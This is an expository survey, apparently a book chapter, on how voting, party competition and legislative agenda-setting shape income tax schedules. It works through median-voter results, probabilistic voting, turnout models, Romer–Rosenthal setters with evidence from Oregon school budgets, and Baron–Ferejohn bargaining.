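A larger exemption shifts the tax from poorer people to richer ones, and any two of these schedules cross only once, so a majority winner exists. With fixed incomes, the winner is the middle group's preferred exemption of 40. Restricting the vote to these schedules rules out a separate top rate, a lower rate for people in low-paid work and subsidies for earnings. The restriction is easy to justify where a constitution requires a single rate, but elsewhere somebody could propose a second bracket.

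Other one-parameter families let the marginal rate vary smoothly with income. In the best-known one, after-tax income equals *k* × *y*^(1 − *τ*), where *y* is income before tax, *τ* measures progressivity, and *k* adjusts to balance the budget. If *τ* is zero, everyone pays the same share of income, and if *τ* is 1, everyone has the same after-tax income. A *τ* of 0.2 would tax the three groups about 2.7, 9.9 and 37.4, which is close to schedule B.

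According to Berliant and Boyer, macroeconomists increasingly use this family because it fits the US tax and transfer system very well. Under some further assumptions, voters have single-peaked preferences over *τ*, so the median voter decides. But even if one schedule fits the data closely, others may be on offer. A, B and C are also close to one another, and voters' disputes over them are about which group pays one or two units more. Raising one bracket's rate and leaving the others alone is a common kind of proposal, but this family does not allow it.

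Gans and Smart proved a more general result, that a majority winner exists if, for any two schedules on the menu, one always leaves incomes more equal than the other whenever they raise the same revenue. Berliant and Boyer point out that when people choose their hours, this condition has to hold for every possible distribution of pre-tax incomes, including some that could never arise under the taxes in question.

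Martínez and Moreno-Ternero (2024), in *Redistribution with Needs*, derive their menu of tax rules from principles instead of choosing it for convenience. They require a rule to treat identical people identically, to respond smoothly to small changes, and to give the same result whether it is applied to two periods separately or together. Every rule that meets these requirements is a mixture of three rules: leave incomes alone, share all income equally, or meet everyone's needs first and share the remainder equally. If voters choose among mixtures of the first two, the majority votes for full equality when most voters have below-average incomes and for no redistribution when most have above-average incomes.

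If voters choose between equal sharing and meeting needs first, the result depends on needs alone. Suppose three people need 10, 10 and 40, so the average need is 20. The first two need less than the average, so they vote to ignore needs and win. The principles limit the options enough to prevent cycles, but a majority can still disregard a minority with high needs. The model also treats incomes as fixed, which removes the main reason for a majority to stop short of full equality.

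A vote on the parameter *p* of a welfare function would also produce a one-parameter menu of tax schedules, since each value of *p* leads to its own best schedule. A majority winner would be guaranteed only if voters' preferences over these schedules also satisfied single crossing or a similar condition.

### Schedules that some voter likes best

Another menu consists of each voter's favourite schedule. Ailsa Röell was among the first to study it, and in 2017 Craig Brett and John Weymark proved that the median earner's favourite defeats all the others under certain conditions, one of which is that wellbeing rises in a straight line with consumption.

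A political argument for this menu is that if candidates cannot commit to their promises, each will enact their own favourite schedule once in office. A vote between candidates is then a vote between their favourite schedules.

Only marginal rates on incomes below the median add to the median earner's own tax bill. The median earner therefore prefers a tax schedule whose rates above the median collect the most revenue, and a maximin planner would choose the same rates there. Below the median, they prefer the rates that a planner who cared only about the richest person would choose, which can be negative. The marginal rate has to rise sharply between the two ranges, and people with somewhat different earning power all choose the same income there.

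Bierbrauer and Boyer (2018), in *Politically Feasible Reforms of Non-Linear Tax Systems*, note that this menu leaves out the schedule a utilitarian planner would choose. Berliant and Boyer add that the median earner's favourite schedule might lose to one that is nobody's favourite but lowers taxes at both ends of the income distribution. The result therefore depends on the assumption that nobody can propose such a compromise. This may be reasonable for an election between selfish candidates who cannot make binding promises, but it is much harder to justify for a referendum or a bill in a legislature, where people vote on the schedule itself.

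In a 1988 paper, James Snyder and Gerald Kramer also had people vote among the tax schedules that individuals like best. Berliant and Gouveia describe this paper as the closest to their own. People in the model can move their work into an untaxed underground sector, which limits how much any schedule can collect from them. Snyder and Kramer found conditions under which preferences over these schedules are single-peaked, so a majority winner exists. The untaxed sector makes the model more realistic, but the vote still excludes compromise schedules that are nobody's favourite.

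### The revenue constraint

Berliant and Boyer argue that theorists have neglected the restriction that every actual tax has to raise enough money. They give two conditions on a menu of schedules.

- Condition P: if a majority prefers one schedule to another, then either the median earner prefers it too or it raises less revenue.
- Condition M: at least one schedule on the menu raises the required revenue. Any schedule that raises too much has a counterpart on the menu that raises exactly the required amount and does not increase anyone's tax.

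If both hold, along with a technical requirement that the menu has no gaps at its edges, the median earner's favourite among the schedules that raise enough revenue is a majority winner. Suppose another schedule defeated this favourite. By condition P, either the median earner would prefer the other schedule, so the first would not be their favourite, or the other schedule would raise too little revenue to be a valid proposal.

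Schedules on such a menu may cross more than once. In a deliberately artificial example from the paper, each person pays either 0 or 1. If a majority pays less under schedule A than under schedule B, everyone in that majority pays 0 under A and 1 under B. A therefore collects money from less than half the population, and B from more than half. The schedule a majority prefers thus raises less revenue, so condition P always holds.

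Schedules A, B and C violate condition P. The poorest and richest groups prefer B to C and the middle group prefers C, so the condition would require B to raise less than C, but both raise 50. A slightly weaker version of the condition must hold wherever a majority winner exists, so it is a good test of whether a menu will produce one. It gives less reason to remove B from the menu, since B is as affordable as the others. In Berliant and Boyer's examples with quadratic taxes, any two schedules must have either the same curvature or curvatures that differ by at least a minimum amount, which excludes small changes in how quickly the marginal rate rises.

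Berliant and Gouveia derive a stronger restriction from the government's budget by assuming that the government doesn't know exactly who its taxpayers will be. Taxpayers are a random draw from a known distribution of earning power, and the government must commit to a menu of tax schedules before it sees the draw. Every schedule on the menu must raise enough to fund the efficient amount of public goods, such as roads or defence, whatever the draw. In their model, the hardest draw to budget for is one in which everybody is identical. A schedule must therefore raise enough from a population made up entirely of people at any single level of earning power, such as all nurses or all surgeons. Under their assumptions, the schedules that meet this requirement cross only once, so the median voter's preferred schedule wins.

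Berliant and Gouveia describe perfect knowledge of the population as the special case, because any uncertainty about the draw is enough for their result. But a country with millions of taxpayers faces almost no risk that they will all turn out to have the same earning power, and a government can borrow or change the law when revenue falls short. If the government could adjust its menu after seeing the draw, cycles would return.

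### Voting on changes to an existing tax

All these approaches limit which taxes people can vote on. Bierbrauer, Boyer and Peichl (2020), in *Politically Feasible Reforms of Non-Linear Tax Systems*, an expanded version of the 2018 paper, limit the changes instead. They allow any existing schedule and ask which reforms a majority would prefer to keeping it. They prove that a majority gains from a monotonic reform if and only if the median earner gains. A reform is monotonic if the change in tax either rises or falls steadily with income, as with a tax cut or a tax increase that is larger for richer people.

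The proof starts from the two ways a small reform affects each person. It changes the equal payment everyone receives, because the government shares any gain or loss in revenue equally, and it changes the person's own tax bill. As in the previous section, people's adjustments to their working hours have almost no effect on their wellbeing. If the change in tax rises with income, everyone below some cutoff gains and everyone above it loses. If it falls with income, the reverse is true. In both cases, the median earner's side of the cutoff contains at least half the population. For a large reform, the same argument applies to each small step along the way, provided that people with higher earning power always have higher incomes.

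For example, suppose a reform cuts the three groups' taxes by 0, 1 and 5. It costs 6, so the payment each person receives falls by 2. The poorest person loses 2, the middle one loses 1 and the richest gains 3, so the reform fails. A reform that cuts taxes by 0, 3 and 4 costs 7 and lowers each payment by about 2.3. The middle and richest people gain, so it passes.

This also explains the cycle at the start of the section. Moving from B to A changes the three groups' taxes by −1, −1 and +2, and moving from A to C changes them by +2, −1 and −1. Both reforms are monotonic, and the middle group gains from each. Moving from C to B changes taxes by −1, +2 and −1. This reform is not monotonic, and it passes even though the middle group loses. Every monotonic reform that passes makes the median earner better off, so a sequence of only such reforms cannot return to where it started. Every cycle must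 therefore include a non-monotonic reform.

However, the theorem does not identify one winning schedule. Many reforms may be available at any point, and Berliant and Boyer observe that the first one adopted can affect where the sequence leads. Their version of condition P for reforms also covers some non-monotonic changes.

### Steep progression around the median

The theorem has implications for the shape of the schedule. Suppose 10 percent of people earn more than 160,000 and hardly anyone earns between 150,000 and 160,000. Raising the marginal rate in that bracket by one percentage point costs each person above it 100 and increases the payment everyone receives by up to 10. Everyone who earns less than 150,000 gains.

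Below the median income, a majority gains from cutting the marginal rate instead. Suppose 80 percent of people earn more than 30,000, and 10 percent earn between 20,000 and 30,000. Cutting the marginal rate in that bracket by one point saves each person above it 100. If the current rate is not negative, the cut lowers the payment everyone receives by at most about 85. The 80 percent gain, and people earning less than 20,000 lose.

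If a series of such reforms takes place, marginal rates should fall below the median and rise above it, with a steep increase in between. There are limits in both directions. Above the median, raising the rate stops being worthwhile once it reduces revenue. Bierbrauer and colleagues show that the revenue-maximizing marginal rate *t* at any income satisfies

*t* / (1 − *t*) = *r* / *e*

where *e* is the elasticity of taxable income and *r* is the share of people above that income divided by the density of people around it (the income multiplied by the number of people per unit of income there). If *r* is two thirds, as it might be at the top of the distribution, the limit is 73 percent at an elasticity of 0.25 and 40 percent at an elasticity of 1. There is a corresponding lower limit for incomes below the median. It matters only when the marginal rate is negative, because it marks the point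 at which a subsidy for earnings becomes so large that reducing it would benefit everyone.

Reforms that a majority supports do not always increase social welfare. A rate cut below the median income has majority support and increases welfare only if the current rate is higher than the rate that maximizes welfare, and a rate increase above the median does so only if the current rate is lower. These results apply to small changes in narrow brackets, so they show the direction in which a majority would like to move rates but not how far.

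### US tax reforms since 1964

In practice most reforms are monotonic. Bierbrauer and colleagues examined annual changes in tax law in 33 OECD countries between 2000 and 2016, using the schedule for a single person without children, and found that 309 of 394 reforms (78 percent) were monotonic. Over longer periods the share was 80 percent in the United States (from 1981), 84 percent in France (from 1916) and 77 percent in the United Kingdom (from 1981). Some of the remaining reforms were monotonic on one side of the median, which can be enough to predict majority support.

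They also analyzed the 11 major reforms of the US federal income tax between 1964 and 2017, using samples of 90,000 to 200,000 tax returns for most years. For each taxpayer they calculated the tax on the same income, adjusted for inflation, under the old law and the new one. Seven of the reforms cut taxes more for richer people. Those of 1990, 1993 and 2012 raised taxes on the top tenth on average, and the 1969 reform cut taxes for the middle and raised them at both ends. The tax changes were not perfectly monotonic in income, because people with the same income can differ in marital status, number of children and type of income.

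They then checked whether the median earner's interests matched the majority's. For each reform, they estimated who gained after accounting for the change in revenue, at elasticities of 0, 0.25, 1 and 1.5. They represented the median earner by people between the 45th and 55th percentiles. The median voter's location is uncertain. In 2016, including people who did not file a tax return would have moved the median to the 44th percentile of filers, while allowing for higher turnout among richer people would have moved it to the 57th, so the two corrections roughly cancel out.

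Across all 11 reforms and all four elasticities, most people near the median gained when most of the population gained, and lost when most of the population lost. Bierbrauer, Boyer and Peichl (2020) call the match "almost perfect" in their policy brief on the same work, *Towards politically feasible and welfare-improving tax reforms*.

Whether a majority gained or lost depended heavily on the elasticity. If people did not respond to taxes at all, the three reforms that raised taxes on the top tenth benefited a majority, and most of the tax cuts did not, though the 1978 reform was an exception. At high elasticities the results reversed, because the tax cuts nearly paid for themselves. At the elasticities that most recent studies support, the tax cuts seem to have left the median earner and most other people worse off.

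The match is therefore weaker evidence about politics than it may appear. Bierbrauer and colleagues compared calculated gains for people in the middle and for everyone else, not votes or opinions. By their calculations, Congress repeatedly passed tax cuts from which most people lost. They note that economists considered much higher elasticities plausible when some of these cuts were being prepared, so politicians may have expected a majority to gain. The calculations also assume that the government covers lost revenue by cutting the equal payment everyone receives. If it borrows instead, voters may see a tax cut and no cost, and Berliant and Boyer ask whether the budget constraint binds when governments reform taxes.

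The evidence on progression is mixed. After 1975 the Earned Income Tax Credit made marginal rates negative for many low-paid workers with children, and it raised marginal rates over the next range of incomes, where the credit shrinks as earnings rise. This pattern matches the prediction for incomes below the median. Marginal rates also rise steeply around the middle of the income distribution in Germany, the Netherlands and France. However, Berliant and Boyer describe later work in which Bierbrauer, Boyer and Emanuel Hansen found that introducing the credit could have made everyone better off. If so, nearly any theory of voting would predict support for it, and its adoption is weak evidence of the median earner's influence.

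Above the median, there was no general move towards higher rates. The theory can explain this if the elasticity is about 1, because higher taxes on the rich would then have reduced revenue. If it is 0.25, a majority would have gained from raising those taxes at any time since the mid-1980s. Bierbrauer and colleagues suggest that tax cuts favouring the rich can also win a majority if they begin at the median and are large enough there. The median earner could therefore support either a tax increase on the rich or a tax cut that mostly benefits them, depending on which is proposed.

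## Theory of parties competing for uncertain voters

In a general election, people choose a party as well as a tax. They may care about its leaders or foreign policy, or vote for it because their parents did. Parties can work out how a tax would affect each income group, but can only guess how strongly each person feels about everything else. Economists call this set-up probabilistic voting. Melvin Hinich (1977) and Peter Coughlin and Shmuel Nitzan (1981) did early work on it, and Lindbeck and Weibull (1987), in *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition*, applied it to taxes and transfers.

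### Votes per unit of wellbeing

Suppose that parties A and B each announce a tax. Every voter adds the wellbeing they would have under a party's tax to their liking for the party itself, and votes for the higher total. Let *φ* (phi) be the share of a group that switches to A for each unit of wellbeing by which A outbids B. If people's likings spread evenly over a wide range, *φ* stays the same however far apart the two offers are. A group of size *n* then gives A an expected vote of

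*n* × [*s* + *φ* × (*v*(A) − *v*(B))]

where *v*(A) and *v*(B) are the group's wellbeing under the two taxes, and *s* is the share that would vote for A if the taxes were the same. A has no control over *s* or over B's offer, so it chooses the tax with the largest sum, over all groups, of *n* × *φ* × *v*. Every vote that A loses goes to B, so B maximizes the same sum. Both parties propose the tax that a planner would choose if each group's welfare weight were its responsiveness, *φ*.

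In a simple example, three groups of equal size share a pot of 120, and wellbeing grows with the logarithm of income. Giving an extra unit of money to a group with income *c* adds 1/*c* to its wellbeing and raises a party's share of the group's vote by *φ*/*c*, where *φ* is the group's responsiveness. If all three groups are equally responsive, both parties offer 40, 40 and 40. If the middle group is twice as responsive as the others, they offer 30, 60 and 30.

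The equal split no longer holds in the second case. Suppose *φ* is 0.5 for the outer groups and 1 for the middle one. When everyone has 40, a party that takes one unit from each member of the poorest group loses 1.25 percent of that group's votes. Giving those units to the middle group wins 2.5 percent of its votes. The party gains from such transfers until the middle group has twice as much as each of the others, when moving another unit would win as many votes as it lost.

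Lindbeck and Weibull showed that the parties also converge when *φ* varies with the gap between the offers. If A and B differed, A would have to give some group more than B does and another group less, because both budgets balance. An extra dollar from A would then add less wellbeing in the first group than a dollar from B, and more in the second. So if B had balanced its votes per dollar across the groups, A could not have, and it could gain votes by moving money from the first group to the second.

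### Why the cycles disappear

If parties know how each person will vote, a rival can usually find a division of the pot that beats the one on offer, as with the cake in the previous section. But when parties are unsure of voters' loyalties, a small change in the tax moves only a few votes, and a party loses more votes by imposing a large loss on a group than a small one.

The three schedules that formed a cycle in the previous section show the difference. After tax, the groups have these incomes:

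| Schedule | Poorest | Middle | Richest | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 32 | 59 | 35,872 |
| B | 18 | 31 | 61 | 34,038 |
| C | 17 | 33 | 60 | 33,660 |

With logarithmic wellbeing and equal responsiveness, the schedule with the larger product of the groups' incomes wins more votes. A beats both B and C, and B beats C. If people voted on the schedules alone, C would beat A with two thirds of the vote. But moving from A to C cuts the poorest group's income by 11 percent and raises the other two groups' incomes by only 3 and 2 percent, so a party that proposed C would lose more supporters among the poorest than it gained elsewhere. The same reasoning works for any number of tax brackets, because each schedule still has a single score.

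The theory requires enough uncertainty about voters' preferences. In the even-spread version, the range of likings must be wide enough that no group ever becomes unanimous. Lindbeck and Weibull's general condition depends on how fast voters' responsiveness changes relative to how fast the value of an extra dollar falls. Logarithmic wellbeing meets this condition if the uncertain part of voters' preferences follows a logistic distribution. No wellbeing function meets it if that part follows a normal distribution, although an equilibrium may still exist.

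### Whom the parties favour

A group is responsive if it has many swing voters, who are close to indifferent between the parties. Both parties court these voters. If low earners lean towards one party and high earners towards the other, the swing voters are middle earners. In Lindbeck and Weibull's model, which takes pre-tax incomes as fixed, middle earners then end up with the highest after-tax incomes. George Stigler called the tendency of redistribution to favour the middle "Director's law". An income tax could not go that far in practice, because high earners could take home more by earning less. Data on taxes and benefits are needed to tell whether budgets do favour the middle.

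The prediction changes if people who see little difference between the parties stay at home. Parties then no longer have reason to favour swing voters. They instead favour groups with a moderate attachment to one party, whose members are undecided about whether to vote.

The tax also depends on whether parties want as many votes as possible or the best chance of winning. The two goals lead to the same tax if the parties are equally popular. Otherwise, parties that want to win favour the more popular party's supporters. This is because one vote changes the result only if all the others tie, which is more likely when the remaining voter supports the more popular party.

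Avinash Dixit and John Londregan studied a similar contest over redistribution in 1996. In 1998 they added party ideology and stressed that political attitudes may depend on income. If attitudes did not vary with income, voters' responsiveness would not either, and the parties would have no electoral reason to favour one income group over another.

### Responsiveness and need

Elections lead to the utilitarian outcome when all groups are equally responsive, but they do not maximize welfare in general. Lindbeck and Weibull's result implies that competing parties choose efficient transfers, meaning that no other affordable set would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. This holds even when transfers cost money to administer. Many divisions of the budget are efficient, however, and the responsiveness of each group determines which one the parties choose.

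A group's responsiveness has little to do with its need. Suppose the poorest group becomes more loyal to its party, so that its responsiveness falls to half that of the other two groups. Both parties then offer 24, 48 and 48 instead of 40 each, although the poorest group needs money as much as before. Even when all groups are equally responsive, the result depends on *φ*, which measures how much people care about their income compared with how much they care about the parties. An AI trained to predict votes would learn weights based on this responsiveness.

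Berliant and Boyer point out another weakness. Once the uncertainty is gone, a majority generally prefers some other tax to the one the parties chose. In a referendum, a split of 30, 60 and 30 would lose to 35, 50 and 35, and the equal split would lose to 45, 45 and 30. The parties' choice is stable only because of party loyalties, which play no part in a vote on the tax itself. Berliant and Boyer also object that the early models moved fixed sums between groups, so they are of little use for studying actual income taxes, which change how much people work.

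In *The Drawbacks of Electoral Competition*, candidates can promise either a public good, which benefits everyone, or payments to particular groups. The outcome is less efficient when more voters do not respond to promises. Adding candidates also reduces efficiency, because they then rely more on payments to particular groups.

### Competition with personal favours

*Efficiency, Welfare, and Political Competition* (Bierbrauer and Boyer, 2016) drops party loyalties and allows any income tax schedule. Two politicians seek as many votes as possible and can also hand out favours unrelated to a person's income, such as money for one district. If there is a stable outcome in which both use the same strategy, they propose marginal tax rates of zero at every income. They still redistribute, but through favours, whose values are spread evenly between zero and twice the average.

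The result depends on the opponent's favours being evenly spread. If they range evenly from 0 to 60, one more unit of wellbeing raises any voter's probability of switching by one sixtieth, so a party does best with the schedule that gives the largest total wellbeing. The model assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to everybody, and a marginal tax reduces the total because people work less. The optimal tax rate is therefore zero, as in the first section's case of equal weights on everyone's money.

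Suppose there are 60 low earners and 40 high earners, and we measure each person's income after tax, minus the value of the effort of earning it. Under a redistributive tax, each low earner has 40 and each high earner has 70. With no marginal tax, they would have 30 and 100. If everyone votes for the policy that leaves them better off, the redistributive tax wins 60 to 40.

Suppose a politician abolishes the marginal tax, charges everyone 30 and gives the money back as random favours worth 0 to 60. Low earners then have between 0 and 60, and a third of them, 20 people, end up with more than 40. High earners have between 70 and 130, so all 40 of them are better off. The redistributive tax loses the vote 60 to 40. Bierbrauer and Boyer proved that favours of this kind can beat any policy that gives up some total wellbeing to make the distribution more equal.

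Before the draw, voters who dislike risk would all have preferred an equal share of the favours to a lottery. The paper counts this as a political failure, along with the absence of redistribution from rich to poor. It treats the model as a theoretical benchmark, since rich countries do have positive marginal rates. One version with a public good has a stable outcome, or equilibrium, only if the good is worth at least twice its cost to each person. If it is worth less, a politician can win by cancelling it and giving large payments to just over half of the voters.

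### Turnout and the strength of support

Parties can also win by giving the other side's supporters less reason to vote. In *Taxes and Turnout* (Bierbrauer, Tsyvinski and Werquin, 2022), voting takes effort, and more of each party's supporters vote when they have more to lose from the other party's victory. Both parties again propose the same tax, which maximizes a weighted sum of wellbeing. The weights reflect both responsiveness and turnout.

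When the cost of voting rises in proportion to turnout, only the second part matters. A group's weight is then

*R* / *W* + (1 − *R*) / *L*

where *R* is the share of the group that supports the right-leaning party when the two taxes are the same, *W* is the average strength of attachment among that party's supporters, and *L* is the same for the left-leaning party. The table applies this to the pot of 120, again with logarithmic wellbeing.

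| Group | Support for the right | Income if attachments are equal | Income if the right's are twice as strong | Income if the left's are twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 20% | 40 | 48 | 32 |
| Middle | 50% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Richest | 80% | 40 | 32 | 48 |

When the right's supporters feel twice as strongly as the left's, they turn out at twice the rate, and the right-leaning party becomes the favourite to win. Yet the tax becomes more redistributive. The left's supporters had less reason to vote, so the same concession removes a larger fraction of that reason. Models with fixed turnout predict instead that a richer set of voters chooses a lower tax.

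Bierbrauer and colleagues illustrate this strategy with the German Christian Democrats. In 2005 Angela Merkel campaigned on a pro-market platform and beat the Social Democrats by only one percentage point, despite a large lead in the polls. The party then adopted many Social Democratic positions and won each of the next three elections by more than 10 points. Turnout fell to postwar lows, and it was lower among potential Social Democratic voters than among potential Christian Democratic ones. This fits the model, but the example covers only one party under one leader, and other things changed as well.

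Higher inequality raises the tax in the model. But if some middle earners become rich and others poor while all keep their old party, the two parties' supporters become more alike in income. When the right-leaning party is strong, this lowers the tax and may cancel the increase.

Berliant and Boyer observe that this model's outcomes may not fit any standard concave welfare function. Such a function never gives a better-off person more weight than a worse-off one. In the last column of the table, the richest group has both the most income and the largest weight. Likewise, in the swing-voter division of 30, 60 and 30, the group with 60 counts double. Describing these outcomes requires weights that can rise with income, as Saez and Stantcheva's method allows.

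### Political weights in actual tax schedules

Positive marginal rates return when Bierbrauer and Boyer add party loyalties to their model. With *e* and *r* as in the previous section, the marginal rate *t* at a given income satisfies

*t* / (1 − *t*) = (1 − *G*) × *r* / *e*

where *G* is the average political weight of people above that income, divided by the average for the whole electorate. If people above some low income are easier to win over than the average voter, *G* is greater than 1 and the marginal rate is negative. Political competition could therefore produce a subsidy for low earnings such as the Earned Income Tax Credit, which is hard to justify with ordinary welfare weights.

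The formula can also be used to infer political weights from a tax rate. Suppose the top rate is 40 percent and *r* is two thirds. With an elasticity of 0.25, *G* is 0.75, so a top earner's dollar counts three quarters as much as the average person's. With an elasticity of 1, the same rate implies a weight of zero. Any estimate of political weights therefore depends heavily on the elasticity.

Several studies have inferred welfare weights from actual taxes in this way. Bierbrauer and Boyer argue that these studies may have measured how easily each group's votes can be won rather than what society thinks is fair. They suggest checking the inferred weights against data on voting behaviour. Even then, researchers would need separate evidence on party loyalty to distinguish its effect from that of favours.

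For the United States, Bierbrauer and colleagues cite work by Jonathan Heathcote and co-authors, who found that tax policy from the early 1980s to the early 2010s was close to the unweighted utilitarian optimum. The turnout model predicts this when the two parties are evenly matched, and the major reforms of the period went in both directions. But the estimate uses the one-parameter family of schedules from the previous section, so it cannot show how much weight each income group received.

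### Parties with factions

In all these models the two parties propose the same tax, although real parties often disagree about it. Lindbeck and Weibull (1993), in *A Model of Political Equilibrium in a Representative Democracy*, found that parties generally take different positions if they care about policy as well as winning. Under certain conditions, the winning policy lies between the more popular party's own ideal and a utilitarian optimum.

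*A positive theory of income taxation* (Roemer 2008) models disagreement within each party. One faction looks after the party's core voters and the other pursues swing voters. Parties can propose almost any tax schedule that keeps marginal rates within fixed limits, but a party changes its proposal only if both factions agree. In a left-leaning party, for example, the swing faction may want to move money from the poor to the middle, but the core faction blocks it. The swing faction blocks a transfer from the middle to the poor.

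Equilibria exist even when parties can choose from a huge range of tax schedules, because few changes please both factions. The left-leaning party offers more to the poor and the right-leaning party more to the rich, while both may treat a broad range of middle earners identically. This prediction is closer to what parties do than complete convergence is, but it is less precise because many pairs of proposals can be stable. The outcome depends on how much influence each faction has. No single weighted sum describes the result, because the tax on poor and rich voters depends on which party wins.

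## Who sets the agenda in tax legislation

After an election, a committee or party leader in the legislature usually decides which versions of a tax bill members vote on and in what order. If members reject them all, existing law applies. The models in the previous section leave out this agenda-setting power because they allow either party to propose any tax.

### The order of the votes

Schedules A, B and C each raise 50 from a poorest, a middle and a richest group. They form a cycle, as shown earlier, because a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose a chair puts two of them to a vote and then puts the winner against the third.

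| First vote | Held back for the second vote | Result if people vote for whichever they like better | Result if people look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| A against C | B | B | A |

If people vote for the schedule they prefer in each round, the one the chair saves for the last vote always wins. In the first row, A defeats B and then loses to C. People who look ahead know that A would lose to C and that B would defeat C, so they treat the first vote as a choice between C and B, and B wins. The chair can still get any of the three schedules to win by choosing a different order.

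McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that when a policy has several dimensions and no majority winner, a chain of majority votes can generally lead from any policy to any other. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved a version of this for a much wider range of preferences.

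For example, schedule A taxes the poorest, middle and richest groups 1, 8 and 41. A chair could first propose taxes of 0, 20 and 30, which the poorest and richest prefer to A. The chair could then propose 19, 11 and 20, which the middle and richest prefer, and finally 18, 32 and 0, which the poorest and richest prefer. After these three majority votes, the richest pay nothing and the poorest keep 2 of their 20. The poorest and middle groups would vote to return to A, but the chair can end the voting before they can do so.

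The theorem proves that such a path exists but does not show that anyone would follow it. The poorest group would reject the first proposal if it foresaw the final outcome. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, also found that a chair can move policy towards the centre of voters' preferences much more easily than away from it.

### Take it or leave it

An agenda setter may have great power even with a single vote on a single number. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models one official who makes a proposal that voters accept or reject. If they reject it, policy goes to the reversion point, which the official cannot change.

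Suppose the median voter's favourite tax rate is 20 percent, the reversion point is 10 percent, and every voter dislikes a rate more the further it is from their favourite, equally in both directions. The median voter then finds 30 percent as bad as 10. Everyone whose favourite is above 20 is closer to 30 than to 10 and votes for 30. A setter who wants as much revenue as possible can therefore obtain 30 percent, or slightly less if the median voter votes yes only when they prefer the proposal to the reversion point. A majority would choose 20 percent over either 10 or 30, but only the setter can make proposals.

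If the median voter's favourite rate is *M* and the reversion point *R* is below it, the highest rate that can pass is 2*M* − *R*. With a median favourite of 20 percent, the setter can obtain 40 percent if the reversion point is zero, but only 25 percent if it is 15. If the reversion point is 20 or more, no higher rate can win and the law stays as it is. A setter whose own favourite is 25 proposes 25 when the reversion point is 10, even though 30 could pass.

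A lower reversion point therefore leads to a higher tax. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without asking them, because rejecting a proposal then does voters less harm. They applied the same reasoning to bills before Congress in the 1970s that would have made federal programmes expire unless members renewed them every few years. The sponsors wanted to cut waste, but expiry would have strengthened the agencies that draft the renewals for programmes a majority was unwilling to lose.

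The formula depends on symmetric losses. When voters' losses have different shapes, the decisive voter may not be the median voter and may change with the reversion point.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon offered a good test because school officials had to put budgets above a legal limit to a local vote. If voters said no, the district could spend only a base amount that depended on its 1916 budget, plus any outside aid. Current officials had no control over the base amount, which varied widely and was zero in many districts.

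Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on budgets for the 1971–72 school year. A reversion below about $211 per pupil was too low to keep schools open. After allowing for income, the tax cost to a typical household and the number of pupils per family, proposals were 14 percent higher in districts just below this threshold than in those just above it, with a margin of error from about 4 to 25 percent. The average first proposal was $957 per pupil.

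The threat was real, since some districts had closed their schools for months after a defeat. Voters also seemed unaware of state aid, which averaged $229 per pupil, and so seemed to overestimate how much school spending would fall if they rejected a budget. The first proposal passed in 69 districts, the second in another 25, the third in 13 and the fourth in 4. Officials rarely cut their proposals by much after a defeat. Of the 42 whose first proposal failed, 16 resubmitted the same budget and three raised it.

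Above the threshold, a 10 percent higher reversion went with proposals about 2 percent higher, whereas the simple formula predicts lower ones. Romer and Rosenthal had already argued that the effect could have either sign when turnout is uncertain, but allowing for both makes the prediction harder to refute. The evidence is stronger for the effect of threatened school closures than for the precise effect of each dollar of reversion.

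A later change in Oregon law gives a cleaner comparison. From 1987 to 1990, districts that lost a vote could still spend at least as much as the year before, not adjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992), a study of 544 New York districts, found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximizers and small ones more as the median voter model predicts. All these votes were about how much to spend, so they support the theory of reversion points but don't test whether the reversion point affects how the tax burden is divided between rich and poor.

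### Rules that hold a tax in place

Agenda rules can also stop cycles. In 1979 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle introduced the term structure-induced equilibrium for a policy that survives because of the legislature's procedures, even though some alternative would defeat it in an open vote. He focused on committees, the division of subjects among them, and limits on amendments.

Voting on one issue at a time is the simplest such rule. In the earlier two-bracket example, three voters' favourite pairs of rates were 10 and 50, 20 and 40, and 30 and 40. The pair 20 and 40 lost to 21 and 42, and no pair was a majority winner. If members can change only one rate at a time, 20 and 40 is stable, because 20 is the median favourite for the lower rate and 40 for the upper one. The rule works this simply only when a voter's view of one rate does not depend on the other, which is doubtful for taxes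 that have to meet a common budget.

Committees can also keep a bill from reaching a floor vote. Suppose schedule B is current law and members who represent the richest group control the tax committee. A majority prefers schedule A, but the richest group pays 39 under B and 41 under A, so the committee never sends A to the floor.

A closed rule, which forbids amendments, helps a committee that wants to change the law. Suppose instead that A is current law and the same committee proposes C, which lowers the tax on the richest from 41 to 40. Under a closed rule, C defeats A with the votes of the middle and richest groups. If amendments are allowed, legislators for the poorest group can move to replace C with B, which both they and legislators for the richest group prefer. B then loses to A, and the law does not change. Legislators for the richest group can prevent this only by voting against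 B, even though they prefer it to C.

Shepsle and Weingast observe in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* that other members can force a bill out of a committee with a discharge petition and can rewrite the committee's proposals through amendments. A committee's power to block and to propose is therefore not enough to explain its influence.

### Bargaining over several rounds

David Baron and John Ferejohn (1989) modelled a legislature with no permanent agenda setter. A member chosen at random proposes how to divide a fixed sum, and the proposal passes if a majority accepts it without amendment. If it fails, the next proposer is also chosen at random. Suppose three members are dividing 60 in tax cuts and do not mind waiting. Each expects 20 on average from another round, so the proposer can win one vote by offering 20, keep 40 and give the third member nothing. If waiting reduces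 the value of the sum by a fifth, an offer of 16 is enough and the proposer keeps 44. All three members have the same expected tax cut before the proposer is chosen, but the cuts they receive are very unequal.

A permanent agenda setter can do even better. Many theorists had concluded that voters who look ahead greatly reduce a chair's power, but they assumed that the chair fixed the whole sequence of votes in advance, usually as a series of amendments. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) showed that the chair regains influence under other kinds of agenda that parliamentary practice allows. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) let the setter choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote.

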